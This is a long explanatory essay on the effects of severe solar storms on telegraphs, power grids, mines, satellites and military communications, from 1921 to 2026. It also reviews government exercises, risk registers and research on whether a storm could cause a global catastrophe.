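The May 1921 storm was about as strong as the 1859 storm. *Intensity and impact of the New York Railroad superstorm of May 1921* (Love, Hayakawa and Cliver, 2019) estimates its intensity at 907 ± 132 nT. It struck a society that used telegraphs and telephones to run railways and distribute news.

Love, Lucas and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of the May 1921 Superstorm on American Telecommunication Systems*, searched newspapers and trade journals and found 35 disruptions with a known time and 38 cases of damage to telegraph or telephone equipment. Wire service in Illinois began to fail on the morning of 13 May, about two hours after the first disturbance arrived, and then recovered. The worst disruption came on the evening of 14 May, when a third disturbance hit. Most of the recorded failures occurred within about the next six hours.

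New York City lost nearly all its telegraph connections. The Associated Press news wire failed, and several railways lost their telephones. In Minnesota, the currents burned out fuses. A fire started in the station at Brewster, New York, and destroyed the building. Engineers restored some links by disconnecting lines from the ground, which removed the path for the stray current. Most of the damage was in the Midwest and the East, where the rock conducts electricity poorly.

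It is doubtful that the storm caused the well-known fire that shut down signals and switches on a railway in Manhattan on the morning of 15 May. Newspapers blamed the storm, but the fire broke out after the global disturbance had peaked, and the head of the railway's electrical division would not commit to a cause. Love and colleagues count the fire only as a possible effect of the storm.

They conclude that modern communications are less exposed to such a storm because they depend less on long grounded wires, while power grids are more exposed. They found just one report of damage to an electricity system in 1921. In the storm of 24 March 1940, ten of the 22 North American power companies that answered a survey reported disturbances. That storm also interrupted service to ships at sea and nearly all American radiotelephone links overseas. On land, fewer than 10% of long-distance telephone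 circuits failed nationally, but about 80% of those out of Minneapolis were down at one point. The national average could therefore have hidden the loss of most long-distance service from one city.

### The mines of August 1972

On 4 August 1972, American aircrews reported about two dozen explosions within 30 seconds in a minefield near Hon La, off North Vietnam. The US Navy had dropped the mines three months earlier. They were designed to detonate when they sensed a passing ship's magnetic field, but a sudden change in Earth's field could also set them off. The Navy decided that a solar storm was responsible, according to a history quoted in *On the little-known consequences* (2018), a paper on the storm. A declassified Navy report described this as highly probable, according to *Blasts from the past* in The Conversation.

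The number of mines is less certain. The paper refers to dozens, while a sailor's memoir cited in Space Weather Archive's *Space Weather in Wartime* (2018) gives more than 4,000. The lower number is safer because it is closer to what aircrews reported at the time, although they may have seen only some of the explosions.

Nobody is known to have lost contact with a commander. The case matters because the mines could fire without an order or a human check, in response to a magnetic signal alone, which the Sun could also produce. The Navy then sped up the replacement of mines that relied only on magnetism. Missile-warning crews use two kinds of sensor for much the same reason.

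The storm also shut down the L4 long-distance telephone cable between Plano, Illinois, and Cascade, Iowa. Investigators calculated that the geoelectric field along the cable reached about 7 V/km, just above the 6.5 V/km at which the cable would switch off. *Outage of the L4 System and the Geomagnetic Disturbances* (1974) attributed this to an extreme compression of Earth's magnetic field by the solar wind. Later work found the disturbance too localised for that explanation and traced it to a sudden strengthening of currents in the ionosphere.

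Canadian grids were strained but did not collapse. In Manitoba, the power flowing along a line to the United States swung from 120 megawatts to 164 and then down to 44. Two small generators tripped, and controllers ordered the voltage on the others raised as far as possible to avoid losing more generators.

A planner who ranked storms by Dst alone would have missed the 1972 storm, which had a Dst of only −125 nT, less than a third of the figure for May 2024. By other measures it was extreme. The CME reached Earth in 14.6 hours, and the flow of protons exceeded 70,000 in the units of NOAA's radiation scale, whose top level starts at 100,000. In the University of Colorado Boulder's *1972 solar storm triggered Vietnam War mystery* (2018), Delores Knipp, who led the research on the 1967 storm, rates the 1972 storm as comparable to that of 1859.

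### A minute and a half in Québec

At 2:45 a.m. on 13 March 1989, Québec's power grid collapsed. The province gets much of its electricity from hydroelectric stations near James Bay, far north of Montréal. The long lines from the stations to the city depended on devices called static compensators to keep the voltage steady. Saturated transformers sent harmonics through the network, and the compensators began to disconnect. Seven failed in 57 seconds, according to a count cited by Abdu Jyothi.

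After the last compensator on the northern network went offline, voltage dropped and all five lines to Montréal tripped. The grid lost 9,450 megawatts of supply while customers were using about 21,350, a shortfall of 44%. Automatic controls cut off some customers as intended, but their designers had not planned for a loss that large. The rest of the grid collapsed in 25 seconds, too quickly for any operator to make a useful decision.

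The utility, Hydro-Québec, explained the slow recovery in a statement two days later, reproduced in the Bureau of Meteorology's *Power Failure in Canada During 1989*. The blackout had disabled equipment that engineers needed to restart the James Bay network. The company bought electricity from Ontario, New Brunswick and two industrial suppliers, and redirected to Québec the output of stations that had been running separately from the main grid to supply customers outside the province. All the power stations and main lines were working again by noon, but some customers still had no electricity because normal Monday morning demand, plus the load from reheating cold buildings, had overloaded local equipment.

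Québec therefore recovered in hours partly because its neighbours still had power to sell. They were still at risk after Québec lost power. Slides published by the National Academies attribute the blackout to the second of two CMEs and place most of the American and European effects later in the storm, as the disturbance spread to lower latitudes. These included damage to the transformer at the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey. Another Salem transformer was damaged that September in a weaker storm, which fits the view that the plant's equipment was unusually vulnerable. However, Boteler (2019), in *A 21st Century View of the March 1989 Magnetic Storm*, calls the story of March 1989 "far from complete".

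Radio users had trouble for much longer than Québec's electricity customers. Speich's *Some of the Terrestrial Effects of AR 5395* reports that flares from the same sunspot group caused almost 60 HF fadeouts between 6 and 20 March, and that two long flares, on 6 and 10 March, caused complete outages of more than 12 hours. During the geomagnetic storm itself, HF communication nearly disappeared. The aurora reflected some higher-frequency signals, at 30 to 300 MHz, so they travelled further than usual. *Review of March 1989 Solar Activity* also lists very-low-frequency radio, which can reach submarines, among the systems affected, but does not indicate that the signals were lost.

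The storm also disrupted space operations. Operators took a whole series of navigation satellites out of service for between a few days and a week because they no longer knew the satellites' positions to within the necessary 30 metres. The US Navy's tracking system had more than 5,000 objects it could not match to its catalogue, and analysts had to identify each one again. Weather satellites stayed under control only with emergency backup systems, and Speich thinks another 24 hours of storm might have been too much for them.

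### October 2003

The Los Angeles Times' *Sun Flare Causes Strong Geomagnetic Storm, Few Problems* described the storm of late October 2003 as the most disruptive since 1989. As the headline suggests, little seemed to have gone wrong at first, but a blackout in Malmö, Sweden, then left 50,000 people without electricity for less than an hour.

Researchers did not link the storm to damage in several South African transformers until 2007. The damage was surprising because South Africa is much closer to the equator than the places where engineers usually expect it. Chinese engineers noticed unusual noise and vibration in transformers, including at a nuclear power station. The storms also caused the 29-hour loss of American military satellite operations described earlier, the clearest public example of an effect on armed forces that year.

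Russian railway circuits malfunctioned on 29 and 30 October. In several other storms between 1989 and 2004, similar circuits falsely indicated that trains were blocking the track, sometimes on and off for three or four hours. Such a fault delays trains but is much less dangerous than a false report that the line is clear. By contrast, a false signal made the sea mines of 1972 explode.

### Messages that did not arrive

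On 4 March 2002, American officers at Bagram in Afghanistan sent a message by satellite radio to warn a helicopter crew not to land on the mountain of Takur Ghar, where enemy fighters controlled the peak. The 21 men on board, who were going to rescue a team of Navy SEALs, never received it. The helicopter crash-landed under fire just after daybreak, and three men died in the fighting that followed.

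A military review blamed poor radios and the terrain. About a decade later, the physicist Michael Kelly read a journalist's account of the battle and suspected plasma bubbles, regions of the night-time ionosphere with relatively few electrons. Turbulence at their edges can scatter radio waves. In *Progress toward forecasting of space weather effects on UHF SATCOM*, Kelly, Comberiate and colleagues (2014) used images from a NASA satellite that had passed over at about the time of the battle. They found bubbles along the path between the helicopter and the communications satellites.

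Johns Hopkins APL's *APL Researchers Find That 'Space Bubbles' May Have Aided Enemy* says the bubble was probably too small to cut the link by itself. Kelly argues that mountains had already weakened the signal, so losing a few more decibels could have been enough. But The Conversation (2014) notes that at most longitudes these bubbles form almost every night around the equinoxes, including in March. Bubbles were probably nearby on many nights when the radios worked, so finding one after the event is weak evidence that the radios would have worked without it.

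If Kelly is right, the case is still worrying for commanders, because communications failed without a solar storm and no forecaster would have issued a storm warning. It also shows how little has to fail, since only one short message was lost. The officers at Bagram knew what was happening and had made their decision, and the rest of the American command system was working.

Timing also made the flares of September 2017 more serious. On 6 September, an X9.3 flare disrupted HF radio for up to eight hours as Hurricane Irma crossed the Caribbean, and another strong flare followed on 10 September. Relief workers and amateur operators were relying on HF because the hurricane had destroyed telephone masts and power lines. Radios that communicate directly over short distances keep working in such a blackout, as MacAlester notes in *Space weather effects on communications systems* (2020), so members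 of a local rescue team could still talk to each other while their island had trouble reaching the outside world.

Over many years, some hurricanes will coincide with solar flares, even though an emergency planner might reasonably treat the two as independent and the chance of both in one week as small. A backup that works on most days can fail on the day people need it.

### Recent storms as tests of present systems

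The storm of 10–12 May 2024 was the strongest since 2003. Weiler and colleagues give its minimum Dst as −412 nT. Satellite navigation became unreliable, satellites lost height and airlines rerouted flights. Strong geoelectric fields developed in the ground, but no grid had an unplanned outage. Grid operators in the United States and New Zealand had taken precautions, which may have helped.

This is good evidence that prepared grids can handle a storm of that size, but the 1859 and 1921 storms were more than twice as strong by Dst.

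The May 2024 storm also allowed a test of earlier warning, because NASA's STEREO-A spacecraft happened to be several million kilometres closer to the Sun than the usual monitors. The shock front reached it 2 hours and 34 minutes before it reached them. Weiler and colleagues later fed STEREO-A's data into a forecasting model, using only information available at the time, and predicted the storm's peak to within 8%. An extra two and a half hours would be valuable to a grid operator, or to a duty officer who has to tell several command posts what to expect. But STEREO-A's orbit carries it away from this position, so regular warnings of this kind would need new spacecraft.

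In November 2025 several eruptions hit Earth in quick succession, including one with an X5 flare. The resulting geomagnetic storm caused GPS errors of more than 10 metres in middle latitudes, where the ionosphere is normally calm, according to a study summarised in *A Severe Geomagnetic Storm's Extensive Disruption of GPS* (Crowe, 2026). *GPS Glitched Across The US by as Much as 33 Feet* (Starr, 2026) reports that the errors extended across the United States. Errors of this size could send a self-driving vehicle out of its lane or a tractor into the wrong row of crops.

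A GPS error of 10 metres could matter to forces using guided weapons, unless their receivers correct for it by comparing two frequencies. It would matter much less to a government trying to communicate, because most networks that get their time from GPS can tolerate it.

On 19 January 2026 NOAA again recorded severe storm levels. No government is known to have lost power or communications on a large scale that day or in November 2025. Published accounts of the recent storms mainly cover civilian users such as airlines, farmers and power companies, so they provide little evidence of what happened inside military networks.

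### What is missing from the record

There is direct evidence that military effects were not reported publicly. In March 1989 the US Air Force handled most forecasting services for the armed forces, and military users reported problems back to it, so the civilian forecast centre did not normally see their reports. NOAA's *Region 5395 of March 1989* adds that some of those reports were classified. The long public list of that month's problems therefore covers mostly civilian ones.

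A storm's military effects can take decades to become public. The first full account of the 1967 false alarm appeared 49 years later. Naval historians had mentioned the exploding mines of 1972 by 2006, but space scientists did not publicise them until 2018, 46 years after the storm. With a similar delay, any such effects of the May 2024 storm would not become public until about 2070.

Civilian records have gaps as well. Space Weather Canada lists only failures matched to a particular storm, and notes that damage that builds up over several storms may never be traced to the Sun. When a transformer fails months after its insulation overheated, the failure can easily look like the result of ordinary wear.

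Some accounts also exaggerate what storms did. One scientific paper says that a storm blacked out the Toronto area in February 1958. An engineering report based on the utility's own information describes only the simultaneous tripping of three transformers in Ontario and a loss of supply lasting about four minutes. Accounts of the Manhattan fire of 1921 and the 4,000 mines of 1972 may be similarly exaggerated. Because dramatic versions get repeated, a history compiled from later summaries can overstate the effects on civilian systems while understating those on military ones.

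Even a perfect record would contain very few relevant storms. Take those of 1967, 1972, 1989, 2003 and 2024, none of which is known to have removed a government's ability to command. Suppose that each had a 45% chance of doing so, independently of the others. The chance of getting through all five would be

0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05, or 5%.

So the count alone can rule out only risks of roughly 45% or more per storm, and only for storms of about that strength. Command systems have several kinds of radio and their own power supplies, which is a much better reason to expect them to survive than this short run of successes.

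## What exercises and government scenarios reveal

On 8 and 9 May 2024, the US government rehearsed its response to a severe solar storm, and a real one hit the next day. Few storms have seriously tested a government, so exercises and official scenarios are useful evidence of how well officials would work together. They are much weaker evidence of whether radios, generators and transformers would keep working, because the scenario's writers decide that in advance.

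### Eight days in January 2028

In a tabletop exercise, officials discuss what they would do as organisers feed them news of an imaginary disaster. NASA's *Space Weather Tabletop Exercise After-Action Report* covers one that it describes as the first to follow a solar storm from end to end. NASA, NOAA, the National Science Foundation and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) sponsored the exercise, and more than 30 departments and agencies took part. Federal officials met at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory in Maryland, while state, local and tribal officials met at a FEMA regional office in Denver.

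The scenario covered 26 January to 3 February 2028 in four modules. Only the federal group played the first module, in which two flares erupted from the same active region almost two days apart. The second flare, an X15, disrupted HF radio, satellite links and GPS. Each eruption also sent a CME towards Earth.

In the second module, the first CME caused a severe geomagnetic storm. Local officials in Montana and North Dakota lost HF radio, and the Denver region sent electricity to the Pacific Northwest, where power was failing. Then a monitoring spacecraft detected the second CME. Its magnetic field was 80 to 90 nT, with a southward component of 50 nT. Even 30 nT would be extreme in a fast solar wind. Participants had about 30 minutes' notice and debated whether that was enough and whether an earlier but less precise warning would help.

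The third module began as the second CME arrived and the storm reached G5. Greater Denver lost power, and participants expected a long outage that would soon overwhelm emergency call centres and hospitals. Mobile phone service, GPS and radio deteriorated. NORAD's catalogue of tracked objects lost accuracy as drag on satellites increased.

The last module covered about four days of recovery. Denver's airport had closed, and engineers found that a large transformer supplying it was damaged. The region now needed its electricity for itself. When NORAD finally restored the catalogue's accuracy, it found that a commercial satellite disabled by the storm was about to hit another satellite, and nobody could prevent the collision.

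### What the participants struggled with

Observers saw information begin to overwhelm participants once the second CME arrived. The simulated alerts copied NOAA's real ones, which were highly technical, and officials at both sites kept asking the space weather experts what the alerts meant. Emergency managers had plenty of data about the storm, but they wanted to know where the power might fail and which communications they would lose. Forecasters warned that such predictions would be uncertain, but FEMA's staff said they would "rather have more information with less certainty".

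The two sites also had trouble communicating with each other. The federal group began briefing Denver, which participants found extremely useful. Both sites had working links throughout, so sturdier radios alone would not have solved the problem. But some of the trouble may have come from running one exercise in two cities rather than from how the agencies normally work.

The most important finding for command is that some agencies' continuity plans did not cover space weather, and those that did were unclear about when to activate them. The country also had no detailed response plan that named who would make the final decision on scarce equipment. An exercise for senior officials in March 2022 had already shown a need for clear lines of communication within government, and the same need came up again two years later.

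The after-action report's six findings call for clearer alerts, joint planning across government, better forecasts, public education, more such exercises and a separate classified exercise. On feedback forms, 93% of respondents agreed that the event had improved coordination between agencies, but this figure measures only their impressions.

The real storm gives better evidence than the exercise. Its eruptions began while the exercise was under way, so key participants had to divide their time between the two. On the second day, NOAA issued its first severe storm watch since 2005. NOAA and FEMA quickly changed a daily national briefing to focus on the storm's effects instead of its causes. FEMA also held a series of calls with the forecasters and all ten of its regions, according to FEMA's *Daily Ops Briefing* (2024), and the State Department sent NOAA's information to more than 260 embassies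 and consulates. These are improvements, but because the storm caused no unplanned blackout, it tested only how agencies share a warning, not how they manage a disaster.

### When one agency suspects a cyberattack

Less than three hours after the second simulated flare, NOAA and the Air Force agreed that the Sun had produced a severe flare and radio burst. Another federal agency contradicted them and suggested that a cyberattack might have caused the radio disruption.

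The organisers wrote this disagreement into the script, so it does not show how often agencies would make such a mistake. Participants also knew the exercise was about space weather, so they could tell that a storm was the cause. They still took the problem seriously, noting that the effects of a storm often resemble those of a cyberattack and that an adversary could take advantage of this.

In 1967, forecasters had the right explanation before everyone preparing to respond had heard it. Faster communications should reduce that delay today, but officials now also have to consider cyberattacks, which can disable a system without any visible jamming.

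A satellite that stops working during a solar storm may have suffered an electrical discharge, an ordinary fault or an attack timed to look like storm damage. Investigators could check whether similar satellites in nearby orbits failed at the same time, or whether radio trouble stopped at the edge of Earth's sunlit side. They would need data from many operators, and NASA notes that US law does not require commercial operators to report satellite outages or loss of control. Requiring these reports might therefore help investigators identify causes more than another solar telescope would.

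Federal participants in the exercise discussed threats to important satellites only briefly and agreed that they needed to discuss them in a classified setting. The after-action report calls a classified exercise "time-critical". Its list of key participants includes people from NORAD and US Space Command, but nobody from Strategic Command, which is responsible for the nuclear forces. The public results therefore give little indication of how quickly an explanation would reach a commander with only minutes to decide.

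The organisers also chose not to include industry or foreign partners. Companies own much of the American grid and most commercial satellites, so the exercise lacked many of the people who would have to switch off a line or move a satellite. Without other governments, it could not explore how an adversary might react to American forces raising their readiness. Such a reaction was probably one of the main dangers in 1967.

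### What official scenarios assume

The main US planning document is the Department of Homeland Security's *Federal Operating Concept for Impending Space Weather Events*, from 2019. It asks each agency to assess how vulnerable its infrastructure and operations are to a storm, including whether it could keep working through one. This is the right question for judging the risk to government, but NASA reports that very few organisations had followed the recommendation by 2024, and several participants said they needed guidance on how to do it.

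As its title suggests, the document is about storms that forecasters can predict. It is less suited to a radio burst, which arrives without warning and could cause a false alarm before anyone has consulted a plan.

Britain publishes a more specific scenario. The Cabinet Office's *Severe space weather*, an entry in the National Risk Register, assumes a storm about as strong as that of 1859, with flares, particle storms, radio bursts and CMEs each likely to occur several times over one to two weeks. Cities that lose power because safety systems trip could get it back within hours, but remote coastal areas that need new transformers could wait several months. Satellite navigation would take several days to recover, and a few satellites would never work again.

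The Cabinet Office expects the catalogue of objects in orbit to take weeks to rebuild, while the American exercise allowed four or five days. Trackers needed several days after the weaker storms of 1989 and 2003, so an estimate of weeks seems plausible. Until the catalogue is rebuilt, analysts would find it harder to tell an accident in orbit from an attack.

The storm scenario includes regional blackouts but not a national one. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) rates a national power outage as unlikely but catastrophic, with a rapid "domino effect" on water, communications and transport. A planner studying the loss of command would need to consider the storm and a national outage together. The storm scenario also leaves out military command and hostile action. Officials may still have considered these, because the register is the public version of a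 classified assessment, as the UK government's *National Risk Register 2025* (2025) explains.

In 2025 the government put the chance of a severe event within five years at 5–25%, according to the National Audit Office's *The UK's resilience to severe space weather* (2026), a report by the body that audits public spending. Over ten years, that range becomes

1 − 0.95² ≈ 10% to 1 − 0.75² ≈ 44%.

Statistical studies suggest a chance of only 1% to 12% per decade for a storm like that of 1859, which barely overlaps with the register's range of 5–25% over five years. Much of the difference probably arises because the register sorts risks into broad bands. A 100-year storm has a 4.9% chance of occurring in five years, just below the 5–25% band, and a slightly more common storm would fall inside it. The 25% figure is the upper limit of the band, so it doesn't mean that such a storm has a one-in-four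 chance.

### The British worst-case report

The science behind British planning comes from specialists who advise the government. *Summary of space weather worst-case environments* (Hapgood, Horne, Angling and colleagues, 2026) describes the most severe conditions each technology might reasonably face, usually those expected once in 100 years. A Space.com article, *A worst-case solar storm could knock out satellites, GPS and power grids*, later brought the work to a wider audience.

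In the worst case for the power grid, the magnetic field changes by 5,000 nT per minute and the local geoelectric field exceeds 20 V/km. The largest spike would last one to five minutes, and smaller ones would recur for hours or days. Hapgood and colleagues say this could cause regional outages and damage "a number of" transformers. Replacing one would take one to two months if a spare were available elsewhere in the UK, and much longer if not. Britain's system operator now holds more spares for this reason.

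A 1-in-100-year particle storm could raise radiation at an altitude of 12 km in high latitudes to 2,400 times its usual solar-minimum level. Poorly protected aircraft electronics might fail often. Airborne command posts on northern routes could face the same conditions, although their equipment may be better protected than an airliner's.

These figures describe hazards, and Hapgood and colleagues deliberately leave out backup systems and other protection. They warn that several systems could fail together and cause further failures that are very hard to predict, but they do not calculate how likely this is. It would be a mistake to assume that one storm would produce all the worst cases, because the strongest geomagnetic storms often come without an extreme particle storm, as in 1859.

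Unusually, the report covers how the public might behave. It expects people mostly to help one another, as many did early in the Covid-19 pandemic. In the worst case, rumours would displace scientific explanations, and foreign governments would spread disinformation or use the disruption to carry out cyberattacks or sabotage. People might also protest if they thought the authorities were restoring power unfairly. Fear of shortages could lead people to stockpile, which would cause real shortages.

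The evidence on how the public would react is thin. In a 2014 telephone survey of 1,010 adults in England and Wales, 46% had never heard of space weather and another 29% knew almost nothing about it. This makes confusion plausible but does not show how people would act. The report also says that the 1989 blackout, which it wrongly places in Toronto, caused no notable change in public behaviour, but that blackout lasted only hours. Hapgood and colleagues themselves say there is no agreed way to measure this risk.

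Even with working radios, leaders cannot achieve much if people distrust them and reject their instructions. The American exercise raised this problem when simulated officials contradicted one another on social media. FEMA's regional staff expected headquarters to supply ready-made public messages, but nobody had written any for a solar storm.

The table compares the main assumptions and omissions.

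| Document or event | Main assumption | Important omissions |
|---|---|---|
| US operating concept, 2019 | Forecasters see the storm coming | Effects on individual agencies, which each has to assess for itself |
| US exercise, 2024 | Two CMEs, a G5 storm and a blackout in Denver | Industry, foreign governments and classified systems |
| UK risk register | A storm like that of 1859, lasting one to two weeks, with regional blackouts | Military command, hostile action |
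| British worst-case report | Extreme conditions for each technology, usually 1 in 100 years | Backup systems and other protection |

British auditors found gaps in how the government uses these scenarios. The government understands some of a storm's direct effects well, but it knows less about how failures would spread through digital services or how a short loss of satellite navigation would affect transport, according to New Power's *Government could do more to prepare for space weather effects, says NAO*. The National Audit Office's *Government has more to do to boost the UK's resilience* reports that the government also has an incomplete picture of how different sectors plan to respond.

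### What forecasters can know, and when

Forecasters first estimate a CME's speed from images of the space around the Sun. In *The Unseen Fury Of Solar Storms*, Wismayer describes watching a forecaster at the Met Office, Britain's weather service, trace the edge of a cloud in two images taken minutes apart. The distance the edge had moved gave a speed of almost 1,300 km/s. A computer model then estimated whether the cloud would hit Earth.

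Small errors in estimates of a CME's initial speed or direction can grow into large errors in its predicted arrival time. In the American exercise, forecasters expected the first CME 30 hours after its eruption, but it took 47.5 hours, averaging about 880 km/s instead of 1,390. The second arrived 12.5 hours late. The organisers chose these delays, but real forecasts can also miss by many hours. If emergency managers call in staff for the predicted time, those staff may be exhausted when the storm arrives.

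The images do not show the direction of the cloud's magnetic field, so forecasters still have to wait until the cloud reaches the monitors at L1, a point about 1.5 million km sunward of Earth. The warning time is then roughly

t = 1,500,000 km / v

where v is the cloud's speed. A cloud moving at 500 km/s gives 50 minutes' notice, while one moving at 2,000 km/s gives only 12.5. The fastest clouds also tend to cause the strongest storms, so the most dangerous ones usually give the least time to prepare. Even then, the first reading may not settle the matter, because the field can turn south hours after the front of the cloud has passed.

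NOAA launched the SWFO-L1 monitor in September 2025. It carries a camera for spotting CMEs and instruments that sample the solar wind. The monitor makes forecasters less dependent on ageing research spacecraft, but it works at L1, so it cannot measure the magnetic field much earlier than its predecessors could.

The European Space Agency's Vigil mission, due to launch in 2031 with American instruments, will watch the Sun from L5, a point 60 degrees behind Earth in its orbit. It will have a side view of CMEs heading for Earth, which should improve estimates of their speed and arrival time. It will also see active regions about four and a half days before they turn to face Earth. The UK has committed about £300 million to the mission, according to Insurance Business' *UK not fully prepared for severe space weather, audit finds*.

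Vigil will not pass through a cloud that is heading for Earth, so it cannot directly measure the magnetic field inside. That would require a spacecraft closer to the Sun than L1 and near the line between the Sun and Earth, as STEREO-A happened to be in May 2024. Participants in the American exercise suggested developing solar sails, which could use the pressure of sunlight to hold a monitor closer to the Sun than L1. None of these spacecraft would give advance notice of a radio burst.

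Forecasting depends on equipment that can fail. Professional Security's *Resilience to severe space weather* reports that auditors called the resilience of the Met Office's space weather service "vulnerable". Governments therefore need a way to get solar data from other countries if their own forecasting centre loses power or communications.

### Testing people and testing equipment

The May 2024 exercise is good evidence that many officials did not know whom to call, what an alert meant or who would make certain decisions. They were confused while discussing a hypothetical storm, and would probably be more confused in a real blackout.

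The Denver blackout, by contrast, was meant to give officials a problem to solve, and is not evidence of how likely Denver is to lose power. Denver lies at a magnetic latitude of about 48 degrees, where the US planning benchmark reduces its 8 V/km field to about 2 V/km before adjusting for local rock. A real storm might produce a stronger field, but the organisers did not need to show that it would, or that the local transformers would fail.

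A tabletop exercise also cannot verify reassuring claims. If an official says that a command centre has three days of fuel, the exercise won't reveal that the generator doesn't start or that the fuel has gone bad. Engineers can find out by cutting the mains supply and running the building on its generator at full load. They can also disconnect a network from satellite timing to see how long its backup clocks last, and measure the currents in transformers during ordinary storms. These tests would not fully reproduce a storm that disrupts all these systems at once.

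Command-post exercises come closer to real conditions because staff work from their usual posts and pass messages over the links they would use in an emergency. The auditors recommend that the UK hold one for severe space weather within three years, with local responders and industry, Professional Security reports. If organisers cut some communication links without telling staff why, the exercise could also test whether staff suspect a solar storm, a fault or an enemy attack.

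## How researchers judge the risk of a global catastrophe

Few researchers have asked directly whether a solar storm could cause a global catastrophe. Most of them focused on electricity and food. Those who looked most closely at the power grid tended to conclude that a global disaster was unlikely, though some still wanted more research. A separate group has modelled how a false alarm could start a nuclear war, but these models are harder to apply to solar storms because they do not treat the Sun as a separate cause of false alarms.

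### The case for a global risk

CENTRA Technology (2011) wrote a paper on geomagnetic storms on behalf of the US Department of Homeland Security, for an OECD project on "future global shocks". CENTRA classed an extreme storm as a global shock because several continents would feel the effects, countries would have to cooperate to repair their transmission systems, and a long outage would harm economies far from the blackout. It thought such a storm was unlikely but could have severe consequences.

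A global shock in this sense is much less severe than a global catastrophe, since a disruption of world trade could qualify without killing many people. The paper also put the 1859 storm at 1,760 nT, about three times its figure for 1989, whereas later research suggests a ratio closer to one and a half. CENTRA called the methods for assessing the risk "still inchoate". Analysts had studied the threat, the weak points and the consequences, but they had not combined these, mainly because their estimates of the threat were poor.

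Kappenman, whose grid simulations produced the most alarming blackout scenarios, went much further in a 2013 conversation with the charity evaluator GiveWell, giving an annual chance of 1 in 100 to 1 in 200 for a storm that could black out the world for years. He argued that the blackout itself would make repairs harder. About 500 large American transformers might need replacing, and one factory can make 30 to 50 a year, so ten factories working only for the United States would need one to nearly two years to replace them. But those factories rely on electricity, skilled workers and parts from many countries, and governments might ban exports of transformers and raw materials to protect their own supply.

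*Classifying global catastrophic risks* (Avin et al., 2018) examines which critical systems a disaster would damage, how the harm would spread around the world, and why efforts to prevent or contain it would fail. A severe solar storm clearly threatens electricity, which water, food and medicine depend on. It is harder to explain how the harm would spread worldwide, because transformer damage would probably be concentrated in certain regions. Loss of command and control would kill few people directly, but it could undermine containment by stopping governments from moving fuel, food and spare equipment to the places that need them.

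The concern about food comes largely from David Denkenberger, an engineer at the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED). In *Feeding everyone if the sun is obscured and industry is disabled* (2017), he and his colleagues included an extreme solar storm among the events that could disable electricity, and with it industry, worldwide. Modern farms need industry for fertiliser, fuel and machinery, and cities need it to bring in and preserve food. The group looked for ways to feed people without it. The work covers how bad a global loss of industry would be and how to survive one, so it gives little guidance on whether a storm could cause such a loss.

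### One disaster during another

A storm might also do unusual harm if it struck a country already in trouble. Baum, Maher and Haqq-Misra described a "double catastrophe" of this kind in 2013. In their example, countries cool the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere, then a war or pandemic stops the spraying and temperatures rise quickly. A solar storm could similarly cut power and communications while a government was managing a pandemic or famine.

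If two kinds of disaster occur independently, the rate at which they overlap is roughly

R = λ₁ × λ₂ × (d₁ + d₂)

where λ₁ and λ₂ are their yearly rates and d₁ and d₂ are their durations in years. Suppose that a severe storm occurs every 150 years and disrupts a country for five weeks, or 0.1 years, and that some other disaster occurs every 100 years and lasts for two. They would overlap about once every 7,000 years. Nearly all of this comes from the two-year disaster, during which a storm has plenty of time to arrive.

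An overlap would not always lead to a global catastrophe, so coincidence alone adds little risk. The formula fails if the storm helps cause the second disaster, for example by starting a war. That would be much more dangerous than a chance overlap.

### Philanthropists look at the grid

GiveWell first reviewed the subject in 2014 because it seemed like a serious risk that might be relatively easy to measure. It guessed, with low confidence, that Kappenman had overstated the chance of a globally devastating storm. Open Philanthropy, which grew out of GiveWell and is now called Coefficient Giving, listed geomagnetic storms among the global catastrophic risks it might work on. After a longer investigation by David Roodman, one of its researchers, GiveWell became more confident in its guess.

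Kappenman's 100-year scenario included a disturbance of 4,800 nT per minute. Roodman concluded that this figure came from a misreading of its original source and might be double the correct value. The Swedish measurements behind it also came from a magnetic latitude of 55 degrees, but Kappenman applied the figure to a band centred on 50 degrees that stretched across the United States. GiveWell found no historical precedent for a disturbance close to this size over such a large and southerly area.

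GiveWell also cited a 2011 review by the Department of Homeland Security, which found that three high-profile reports had all relied on Kappenman for their estimates of the consequences. Their similar conclusions therefore reflected little more than one expert's opinion.

In *Coming Down to Earth*, Roodman (2015) examined whether large currents destroy transformers within minutes. Most of the best-known failures did not happen that way. Two transformers in Québec failed from excess voltage in March 1989, when the dams briefly kept feeding them power after the collapsing grid had cut them off. Those at the Salem nuclear plant took ten days to fail, and the plant was unusually exposed because it stood on resistive rock beside the highly conductive Atlantic. In South Africa, gases from chemical breakdown began to build up in the cooling oil of eight transformers after the storm of October 2003,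 and the transformers failed over the following weeks or months.

Laboratory and field tests were mostly reassuring. Japanese engineers passed 200 amperes of direct current through a scaled-down transformer of a vulnerable type. Its temperature rose by 110°C over 20 to 30 minutes and then stabilised. The engineers concluded that such events would do little to shorten a transformer's life. Engineers in Finland and Québec reached similar conclusions from tests on full-size transformers. But nobody had tested an old transformer under a normal load with a current that varied as it would in a real storm.

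Engineers at ABB, a major manufacturer of transformers, also used computer models to predict that the great majority would survive. Roodman gave their prediction less weight because ABB had not published enough detail for outsiders to check it. However, a graph by Kappenman showed more American transformers failing after the storms of 1982 and 1989, though Roodman could not obtain the data behind it.

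Roodman suggested that moderate currents might do more damage than extreme ones, because they can overheat a transformer's insulation without being strong enough to trigger a protective shutdown. A severe storm could then cause hundreds of transformer failures over the following year and use up the world's spares. This would be expensive and perhaps deadly, but governments would probably still have working communications and time to respond. It is therefore less likely to cause a loss of command than a sudden, widespread blackout.

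In *The risk of geomagnetic storms to the grid* (2015), Roodman concluded that some researchers had overestimated the danger. He still could not rule out a months-long blackout across several American states, and he wanted more research. These views are compatible because research can be worth funding even if it is unlikely to prevent a disaster. For example, a $5 million programme that could prevent a $1 trillion loss would be worth the money on average if its chance of doing so were better than 1 in 200,000.

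### Whether ALLFED changed its mind

In 2024, Denkenberger and two ALLFED colleagues released the Rivers study of transformer overheating with a statement about what it meant for their work. They did not think the reviewers' corrections would make a storm "a likely cause of global catastrophic food failure". They saw "little to no risk of a global catastrophe" in near-term predictions, but warned that the risk to particular regions could still be substantial.

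This appears to be a marked change in Denkenberger's view. Others have quoted an earlier, informal estimate in which he gave about a 10% chance of losing industrial civilisation this century, based on the solar particle bursts of AD 774 and 993. The earlier estimate concerns industry and the newer statement concerns food, but it would be hard to believe both.

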